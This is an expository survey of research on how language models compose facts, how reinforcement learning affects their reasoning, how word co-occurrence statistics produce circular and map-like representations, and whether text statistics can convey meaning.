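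Changing the network's design may not be enough under normal training. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed a looped transformer that turns the bridge back into a word vector before the second pass. Existing designs answered at most 1.2 per cent of questions whose bridge had never served as a bridge in training. Two of the three new variants answered almost all of these questions when trained only to predict answers. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, one of the two failed completely, and the other reached an average peak of 78 per cent and then declined.

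Small changes to the training text may help more. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that models can solve artificial tasks when the training data also includes trivial examples that map each bridge to itself. But Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of internal steps, and the number of layers needed grows linearly.

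### Facts that a model can state but not use

Most of the evidence for these limits comes from small models in artificial worlds. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on real entities. Without written steps, the models correctly answered 51 to 54 per cent of two-step questions based on facts from their original training. After fine-tuning had replaced the first fact with a new one, they correctly answered only about 30 per cent. For instance, a model that had learned that a person was now a citizen of Japan could name the country but often not its head of state.

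Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan" without changing the middle-layer activations that the second step uses. These activations still resembled those for the old country more often than those for the new one. When Shi replaced them with those the original model produces when given text about the new entity, one model's accuracy rose from 21–28 per cent to about 54 per cent. A training method that targets these activations raised accuracy on the full set of questions to 71 per cent.

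This suggests that in the earlier failures, the models could carry out the second step, but fine-tuning had stored the first fact in a form that the second step could not use. It also fits the finding that models trained on direct statements about Andoria learned an association in different layers from the relation itself. But Shi's method relies on bridges that the model already has facts about, so its results do not explain why two newly taught facts fail to combine.

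Models can also fail when both facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models the birth years of three people and three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The models then had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Random guessing would be correct 33.3 per cent of the time. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, scored about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

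These were base models, and later training can make a large difference. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compares two ways of training a base model further. Both left its factual knowledge practically the same, but one left it far better at combining facts than the other did. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, so that a model learns facts in a form it can reason with.

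### One map for right and wrong answers

Sometimes a model gets from one fact to another through a simple association between possible answers. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, compared predictions for pairs of prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They put about 10,000 different words in place of X and recorded the model's score for each city after the first prompt and each country after the second. They then fitted a linear map from one set of scores to the other:

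country scores = W × city scores + b

W contains a weight for each pair of a city and a country, and b adds a fixed amount for each country. Peng and colleagues fitted the map on half the words and tested it on the rest. Its predicted country scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual ones.

The map also helps predict what happens when a model learns a new fact. The researchers fine-tuned a model on facts, such as that a person lives in Shanghai, then tested whether it gave the right country for that person.

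| Fact learned → fact tested | Correlation of scores | Correct after fine-tuning | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| city → country | 0.89 | 53.7% | 0.8% |
| city in English → city in Spanish | 0.70 | 39.1% | 0.4% |
| chief executive → company | 0.55 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| X + 1 → X + 2 | 0.93 | 0.0% | 9.1% |

The last row shows that a strong correlation can still lead to wrong answers. The map for the two sums gives the highest weight to repeating the same number, so a model that learns "X + 1 = 5" also tends to answer 5 for X + 2. Incorrect weights cause errors with cities too. After learning that someone lives in Indianapolis, the model placed that person in India, which had a weight of 0.15 in the map, compared with −0.05 for the United States. Peng and colleagues attribute such weights to superficial similarity between names.

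In other cases, the weight is right but another answer is too common. The map correctly links Helsinki to Finland, but the model answered Sweden, which had a much higher probability to begin with.

To find out where the map comes from, the researchers replaced the model's inner layers with an average of the word vectors and one small network. After training on examples that paired cities with countries, this reduced model gave the right country for 97.7 per cent of new people. When the researchers shuffled the countries, so that Paris was paired with China, for example, the figure fell to 22.7 per cent. The word vectors therefore already contain much of the connection between cities and countries. This lets a model make some inferences with little computation, but the model makes the same kind of inference when the connection is false.

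### What reasoning draws from the corpus

A corpus is unlikely to contain the answer to a calculation with arbitrary numbers, but it may contain many examples of how to do one. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions to identify the documents that affect a model's answers to reasoning questions. The influential documents tended to show a procedure rather than the answer. For a question about the slope of the line through two points, for example, an influential document could show how to calculate the slope for a different pair of points.

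Computer code contains many procedures, and pretraining on it improves reasoning. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trains models on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Training on sequences from different algorithms improved different reasoning skills, even though the sequences contained no facts about the world.

A model can be more accurate on some problems than others even when the same procedure in its training text solves them all. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that accuracy depends on how common the task and the answer are in text, even if the task is purely mechanical. One of its examples is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Moving letters by 12 places is no harder in principle, but people rarely do it online, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

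The effect of common answers arises because a model combines uncertain evidence with expectations. Suppose a model's decoding favours a rare word over a common one by 20 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as likely in that position in ordinary text. The combined odds then favour the common word by 5 to 1, even though the cipher spells the rare one. This is the same kind of error as placing a resident of Helsinki in Sweden. Writing out each letter should help, because a model is much less uncertain about a single letter than about a whole word.

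### What reinforcement learning adds

Current systems can write out many steps of working before they answer, so the failures on two-step questions don't show their limits. For example, when OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, it said one of its models had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A model can't find the complete proof of a new result in its training text.

Such models learn from more than the statistics of a corpus. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model therefore learns from which attempts work, information that predicting the next token does not provide. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new abilities or mainly makes a model use existing ones more reliably.

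*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model, before that training, solved them in 23.5 per cent of single random attempts, and solved each of the 29 at least once within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting answers better, while longer training modestly improved reasoning. However, the problems were easy and had numerical answers, which a model can sometimes reach by faulty reasoning.

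*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) notes that base models already backtrack and check their work, and cites evidence that just starting an answer with a word such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL in one model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that pretraining sets the upper limit on what any later training can achieve.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in some studies, base models catch up with models trained with reinforcement learning when they get enough attempts, while in another, the trained models produce solutions that the base model does not. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that both can be true. If a base model never solves a problem, there are no successful attempts to reinforce. If it often does, training makes success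 more reliable. New behaviour is most likely to appear on problems at the edge of the base model's ability.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a proof takes 200 correct decisions, and a base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.9. It will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Raising the probability of each correct decision to 0.99 raises the success rate to 13 per cent. The base model could in one sense already find the proof, although in practice nobody would have seen it do so.

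New abilities could also come from combining old ones. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones, with f(x) and g(x) becoming f(g(x)). A base model might be good at both operations but rarely apply one to the result of the other, because that combination is rare in its training text.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact, using chess and a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. In chess, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final performance well for a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the same pattern appeared in mathematics. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore depends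 on the pretraining before it, so no fixed percentage of a model's ability belongs to each stage.

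## How calendars, timelines and maps arise from word counts, 2023 to 2026

Language models can do simple calendar arithmetic without writing out any steps. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave three models prompts such as "Four months from January is" and "Two days from Monday is", covering every starting month or day and every interval up to a full year or week.

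| Model | Months, correct out of 144 | Weekdays, correct out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 143 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 8 |

The models' activations for the months lie on a circle in calendar order, and so do those for the days of the week. Researchers can't see such shapes in lists of thousands of numbers, so they use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which the activations vary most, then plot the activations along those directions.

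### Circles and curves inside language models

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to another point on it and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has both circles, but its arithmetic is about as accurate as random guessing. This suggests that the circles come from something other than learning to calculate.

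In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) found that GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999 form a single bending curve. The order of the years along it had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. In an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors, the names of colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel. Modell and colleagues also found that the circles of months and weekdays bend up and down in a third dimension.

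These bends are often called ripples, and the most detailed study of them concerns the number of characters in the current line of a text, a quantity that no word names. A model has to track this number to predict line breaks when the text has a fixed line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents counts from 1 to 150 along a twisting curve, and that six dimensions capture 95 per cent of its variation. When they replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the part for another count, the model broke the line in a different place. They describe the ripples as a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing the counts along a straight line, which would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart.

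### Why twelve months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derive these shapes from counts of word pairs in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They use the matrix M* from the theory of word2vec, whose strongest patterns supply the coordinates of the word vectors. In 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, the value of M* for two months depends almost entirely on the time between them. For example, January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. This is called translation symmetry because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount leaves their association unchanged.

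Suppose that the association halves with each month of separation. The calendar wraps around, so no two months are more than six apart:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M* | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In the full twelve-by-twelve table, each month's row is the previous month's row shifted one place to the right, so the same number repeats along each diagonal. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines.

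To see why, place the months on a clock face, so that each has an angle θ of 30° times the number of months since January. The pattern cos θ gives 1 to January, 0.87 to February, 0.5 to March, 0 to April and −1 to July. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives each month a sum over all twelve months. If c(d) is the association at a distance of d months, the two months that lie d before and d after contribute

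c(d) × [cos(θ − 30°d) + cos(θ + 30°d)] = 2 × c(d) × cos(30°d) × cos θ

The right-hand side is cos θ times a number that is the same for every month. The month itself and the month six places away also contribute a fixed multiple of cos θ. The table therefore only stretches the pattern, by a factor of

λ = 0.64 + 2 × (0.32 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0 − 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 0.87) − 0.01 ≈ 1.27

The pattern sin θ has the same factor, since it is the cosine pattern moved along by three months. Scaling both patterns to length 1 means dividing them by √6, and multiplying by √λ then gives the coordinates of each month:

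(0.46 × cos θ, 0.46 × sin θ)

The twelve months lie in calendar order on a circle of radius 0.46, with January at (0.46, 0), April at (0, 0.46), July at (−0.46, 0) and October at (0, −0.46).

The same argument works for waves that go through two or more cycles a year:

| Cycles per year | Number of patterns | Factor λ | Height of the wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.89 | 0.40 (same for all months) |
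| 1 | 2 | 1.27 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Principal component analysis captures only differences between months, so it leaves out the pattern in the top row, which is the same for every month. The two strongest remaining patterns form the circle. The next pattern adds a third coordinate of 0.32 × cos 2θ, which is high in January and July and low in April and October. This bends the circle into a saddle shape, as in Modell and colleagues' side view. The faster waves add more numerous, smaller ripples.

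Leaving out the fastest waves has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues observed in Claude's representations of character counts and call ringing. With only the waves of one and two cycles, the dot product of two months' vectors falls from 0.32 for a month with itself to −0.16 for months four apart, then rises to −0.11 for months six apart. The associations in the table fall steadily with distance, so the rebound comes only from squeezing them into four dimensions. The proof from word counts doesn't cover character counts, but they produce similar curves because nearby counts also need similar vectors and there are few dimensions to put them in.

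Real months fit the theory well. Their association in Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with distance, as in the example, except that a month's association with itself doesn't fit the curve. This doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to all twelve diagonal cells adds that amount to every factor and keeps their order the same. A larger discrepancy is that the simplest version of the theory assumes M* has no negative factors, while in Wikipedia about half are negative. As a result, Karkada and colleagues usually can't predict a shape's overall size, but they do predict the frequencies and relative heights of its waves. When they treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the 365 dates also formed a loop with the predicted waves.

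### Timelines and maps

Years don't wrap around, so a timeline has two ends. Karkada and colleagues proved that if association falls exponentially with the number of years between two dates, the patterns are still sine and cosine waves, but they no longer fit a whole number of times into the timeline. The slowest wave covers between half a cycle and a full one, and the next between one cycle and one and a half. Plotting one against the other gives an open horseshoe instead of a closed circle. The strength of each wave is

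λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

Here k is the frequency of the wave, and σ measures how slowly the association falls with distance. At high frequencies, doubling k divides the strength by about four and halves the height of the ripple.

Word vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed these curves, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others, which breaks the symmetry. Activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B followed similar curves. But its tokenizer splits years into single digits, so the activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were also similar to each other, which word counts don't explain.

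On a map, the distance between two places plays the role of the time between two dates. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that association falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. Because states are not evenly spaced, the patterns are not exact waves and they had to compute them numerically, but the strongest patterns still change slowly across the country. The researchers found similar patterns in word vectors and in Gemma. They left out Gemma's strongest pattern, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

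### Reading off a date or a place

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed that a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of events, from a language model's activations. Such a probe can only multiply each number in a vector by a fixed weight and add up the results. It works even when the vectors for places or dates lie on a curved surface or a rippled line, which may seem odd.

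It works because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On an open timeline, the slowest wave rises from one end to the other. If it covered exactly half a cycle, it alone would account for 98.6 per cent of the variation in the date, and faster waves could correct most of the rest. The approximation is harder on a loop such as the calendar year, because the day number jumps from 365 back to 1. One sine wave accounts for 61 per cent of the variation, three for 83 per cent and ten for 94 per cent.

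Karkada and colleagues proved a general limit on the error for evenly spaced words. As a probe uses more of the strongest patterns, the unexplained variation falls at least as fast as one over their number for a timeline, and one over the square root of their number for a map. Halving the limit therefore takes about twice as many patterns for dates and four times as many for places. In a test, they trained probes on 60 randomly chosen years from 1900 to 2020. The training error fell at about the predicted rate until the number of patterns reached 60. At that point, the probe could fit the training years perfectly, but its error on the other years was highest. A standard penalty on large weights avoids this problem.

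A linear probe can succeed even when the model doesn't store the quantity on a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues fitted one to the character counts in Claude, and it explained 98.5 per cent of the variation, although the counts lie on a strongly twisted curve. Researchers also dispute whether such probes show that a model knows about the world.

### Deleting the months from the table

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on how often the months occur with each other. They built M* for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set the value for every pair of months to 0, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table.

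The months still formed a circle in the correct order. (The researchers left *May* out when choosing the directions for the plot, because of its other meaning.) The dot products of the months' vectors also closely matched the deleted associations. The information must therefore have come from the months' associations with other words. Vectors with one dimension for every word could reproduce the altered table exactly, including the deletions, but vectors with 1,000 dimensions can capture only patterns that many words share.

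Many words are seasonal. *Ski* is more common in texts about winter, and *beach* and *hurricane* in texts about summer. The time of year is a latent variable, an unstated factor that affects which words occur. Karkada and colleagues model it by giving each word i a peak time tᵢ:

P(word i at time t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g is highest at the peak and averages 0 over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

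P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

K depends only on the time between the two peaks, so the translation symmetry follows from the model and doesn't have to be assumed. Suppose that g is a cosine wave with a height of 0.8. A word that peaks in January is then 1.8 times as common as its average in January and 0.2 times as common in July. K is also a cosine wave, with a height of 0.8²/2 = 0.32:

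| Time between the peaks | Co-occurrence compared with chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.32 times | 0.28 |
| 3 months | 1.00 times | 0 |
| 6 months | 0.68 times | −0.39 |

The yearly pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows. If PMI is approximated by K, each seasonal word adds 0.16 to the pattern's factor, so 1,000 of them spread evenly over the year give a factor of 160. The yearly pattern in the deleted 12-by-12 block has a factor of only 1.92, so removing the block disturbs the full pattern by about 1 per cent of its strength. Karkada and colleagues prove that this disturbance shrinks towards zero as the number of seasonal words grows. The 144 altered cells are also a tiny part of the full table's 625 million.

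December's value in an eigenvector is proportional to a weighted sum of all words' values, where each word's weight is its association with December. Deleting the other months removes a few terms from this sum, but *ski* and hundreds of other winter words still pull December towards the same part of the circle.

A smaller experiment supports this account. Karkada and colleagues made a table of just the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with the months' associations with each other set to 0. The months still came out in the right order, but not when the number words from *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of helper words, and it was lower for seasonal words than for random ones. The experiment shows that a few seasonal words are enough to order the months. It doesn't show that a program could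 find those words without the months, because the researchers had picked them by their similarity to the months in ordinary word vectors.

Chiang and colleagues found the same kind of robustness for analogies, but with yes-or-no attributes instead of a continuous variable. Real words have both kinds of property, such as the gender of *queen* and the season of *beach*. Karkada and colleagues also analysed a model with both kinds and found that each has its own patterns, so circles and analogies can exist in the same set of vectors.

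The experiment changed cells in a table, not the text. Deleting every sentence that names two months would also have removed some of the months' associations with other words. The researchers did not train a language model on text edited this way.

### From broad categories to narrow ones

Categories have neither a direction nor a cycle, but word counts can explain their geometry too. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that links each word to a more general one. Its links lead from *owl* to *bird*, then to *animal* and finally to *organism*. Nava and Wyart found that the association between two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. For a set of words about organisms, the fitted formula was

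M* ≈ 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × number of links)

This gives 0.57 for *bird* and *animal*, which are one link apart, 0.17 for *bird* and *fish*, which are two apart, and 0.01 for *bird* and *flower*, which are four apart. Applying the formula to seven words produces these leading patterns:

| Words with one sign | Words with the opposite sign | Factor λ |
|---|---|---|
| all seven | none | 3.47 |
| plant, flower, tree | animal, bird, fish | 2.71 |
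| flower | tree | 1.80 |
| bird | fish | 1.80 |

The seventh word, *organism*, has a value of 0 in every pattern but the first. The broad division between plants and animals is stronger than the narrower ones because it involves more words. Nava and Wyart proved that broader divisions are stronger in any regular tree of this kind where association is positive and falls with distance.

They then sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, excluding words with several meanings. In both word vectors and the output vectors of the language model Gemma 2B, the leading patterns matched the predicted ones much better than they did when the words were shuffled.

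Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier argued that language models arrange categories in a way that is useful for predicting text. For example, a model should be able to change a bird into a fish without making it any less of an animal. This requires the difference between the vectors for *bird* and *animal* to be perpendicular to the vector for *animal*, and in Gemma such differences are close to perpendicular. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angles in vectors computed from the exponential formula alone. The angles are therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for categories, though they don't rule one out.

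Categories of people and places often have names with several tokens, which the theory doesn't cover. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied these categories in the middle layers of four models in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They fitted linear maps between the activations for a name, such as *Osaka*, and those for the category above it, here *Japan*. To check that the maps captured more than individual facts, they fitted them on some branches, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

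In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right category for 52 per cent of research topics, 68 per cent of places and 93 per cent of organisations. They worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. Some mistakes resemble those of a method based on which words appear near each other. For example, the maps correctly classified a dolphin as a cetacean, but then wrongly as a fish.

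Sakata and colleagues also used the maps to edit activations. When they subtracted the direction for India from the activation for Silvassa, an Indian city, and added the one for Japan, the model's output placed Silvassa in Japan. The same method failed to make the model identify LeBron James as a tennis player. Such edits succeeded in 35 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the subject. Maps fitted on one subject often worked for reading categories in another, but mostly failed for editing them. So being able to read a category from an activation doesn't mean that the model uses the same directions for its predictions. The arrangement of categories was still similar across subjects, as one would expect if association falls with distance in each.

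### What context adds

Static word vectors have one point for each word, so the theory predicts seven points for the days of the week and nothing between them. A language model could have points in between, because its activations depend on context. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

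In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

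The gaps don't seem to represent doubt between two days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activations stayed close to one day's direction and moved towards the centre of the circle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, though they note that continuous quantities such as colour may behave differently. They also cite work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to calculate.

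Context has a clearer effect on words with several meanings. In static vectors, *May* lies off the circle of months because the word also expresses possibility. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion through all the layers of Gemma 2 2B when they gave the model only the name of the month. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer until *May* took its place between April and June. The proofs apply only to static vectors, so they explain where the circle comes from but not how the model moves a word onto it.

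## Whether text statistics amount to knowledge of the world, 2020 to 2026

Word counts can place the months on a circle and the US states on a rough map, and a simple probe can read a place's coordinates from a language model's activations. Some researchers conclude that the model has learned about the places, while others think it has learned only how people write about them. They disagree partly about what it means to know something and partly about which explanations the experiments rule out.

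### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a real window opened. A corpus contains the words but not the window or the speaker's wish, so a model trained only on the corpus never encounters the intents that the words express.

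To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, and asks for suggestions. The octopus may have noticed that *coconut* and *rope* occur in the same contexts as *mango* and *nail*, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to reply when A mentioned ropes and nails. When a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

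The story supports two claims. One is that the octopus doesn't know what *coconut* refers to, since it couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects. The other is that its replies will eventually expose it, because people keep having new things to say and it would have to memorise infinitely many answers. The second claim has become less plausible. Present-day assistants can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, and they don't need to memorise every answer, because transformers treat similar contexts alike. They have also learned from far more text than the small talk of two people.

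These assistants don't refute the argument about form alone, because many also train on images, and reinforcement learning rewards them for answers that work. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some aspects of meaning from such additional data. They point out that children don't learn a language from passive exposure either, citing Dutch children who choose to watch German television but don't learn German from it.

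In 2021, Bender and three co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning, and the phrase became a slogan for the sceptical view. Potts, Icard and colleagues replied in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that such scepticism might be premature. They thought it far from obvious that these models could ever understand language, but knew of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

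Part of the dispute depends on the kind of meaning in question. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes an expression's standing meaning, which is the same in every context, from what a speaker intends to communicate on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller deny that a model can learn either from form. Their critics have mostly tried to show that a corpus contains evidence of standing meaning.

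### Proofs about meaning and text

The critics' main reply is that people write to tell each other things, and usually try to say what is true. Text statistics therefore carry traces of the world they write about. Bender and Koller discuss the example of programmers publishing tests such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which check that two expressions have the same value. Programmers normally write tests that pass, so a model could use them to work out what code does.

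Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether such assertions are enough. Their idealised learner can find out, without error, whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one equal to "2 + 6" to represent the value. Any other expression with that value gets the same representative.

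The method can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages, each with its own hidden number M, whose programs test whether a number n is less than M. Suppose the learner has asked about every n up to 1,000 and the answer was always yes. M could be 1,001 or infinite, and some programs the learner hasn't asked about would give different results in each case. The same kind of uncertainty remains after any finite number of yes answers.

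This standard is strict because the learner has to be right in every possible context. If M were at most a million, about 20 questions would be enough, since each could halve the remaining range. A person who had only the same answers would also fail, so the proof concerns the limits of the evidence rather than a weakness of language models. Merrill and colleagues don't claim a proof for natural languages, although they expect those to be harder.

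A follow-up, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), found that language models can emulate meaning in artificial languages. It also proved that natural language lacks the transparency that made this easy. For example, someone may believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, although both names refer to the same person.

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more positive result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round.

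In the simplest version of the proof, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that equally many people have no cat, one cat and two cats, and the only available sentences are "I have no cat", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". Someone with two cats can truthfully say either of the last two. If 1,200 people write two sentences each, the expected counts are:

| First sentence | Followed by "I have a cat" | Followed by "I have two cats" |
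|---|---|---|
| I have a cat | 500 | 100 |
| I have two cats | 100 | 100 |

After "I have two cats", people are as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat themselves. This equality holds exactly when the first sentence entails the second. After "I have a cat", they are five times as likely to repeat themselves as to say "I have two cats", so "I have a cat" doesn't entail "I have two cats". Someone who had only the counts could work out which sentence entails the other without knowing what a cat is.

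Real speakers don't choose sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also considered speakers who try to be informative and brief, and who gain nothing by repeating what the listener already knows. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

P(x, then y) / P(x, then end) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then end)

The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x, and the right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. If x entails y, adding y after x is as redundant as repeating y.

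Counting can't supply these probabilities for sentences of normal length. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting would require about 10 billion sentences of text for four-word sentences, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about 10 million times as much. A model would have to estimate the probabilities by generalising from similar sentences.

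In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance on several collections of sentence pairs, and worked better with models that predict text better. According to the theory, entailed sentences should be less likely to follow than others, but they were mostly more likely to. Exceptions included sentences that differ only in *and* and *or*.

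The theory's assumption that speakers avoid redundancy was evidently wrong. In books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.2 and 1.9 per cent of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. By a cautious estimate, speakers who avoid redundancy would produce at most one such sentence in 22,000. People repeat themselves for many reasons, such as to draw a conclusion or explain a point. The experiment is good evidence that the probabilities reflect relations between the meanings of sentences, but it doesn't confirm the proof's explanation of why they do.

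### Comparing text models with image models

Entailment is a relation between sentences, so it doesn't connect them to things in the world, such as cats. One test for such a connection is to compare models trained on text with models trained on images. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models improve, they converge on the same representation of reality, whatever data they are trained on.

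The argument uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. Suppose that photographs and captions record the same events, and that each event has exactly one possible photograph and one possible caption. Any two events then occur together equally often in the photographs and in the captions, so their PMI is the same in both. Some training methods produce vectors whose dot products match PMI, as word2vec's approximately do. Such a method would find the same similarities whether it was trained on the photographs or the captions.

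Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic. Many captions fit one photograph, words can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and it's hard to express a belief in free speech in a photograph. Still, the argument's prediction holds for colours. Vectors based on which colours occur together in images arrange the colours roughly as people perceive them, and so do vectors from models trained on text.

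Huh and colleagues then tested whole models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they used an image model to find the 10 most similar pictures and a language model to find the 10 most similar captions. The score was the average share of those 10 captions that belonged to the 10 pictures. Better language models had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in 10. They left open whether this was strong or weak agreement.

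Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, showed that the score depends heavily on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the 10 nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. In a much larger collection, an image model can find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model can find captions about the same make of car.

| Collection | Neighbours compared | Agreement between text and images |
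|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 10 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 10 | 0.008 |

Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall in agreement between text and image models. That agreement stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, whatever its size. Text and image models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

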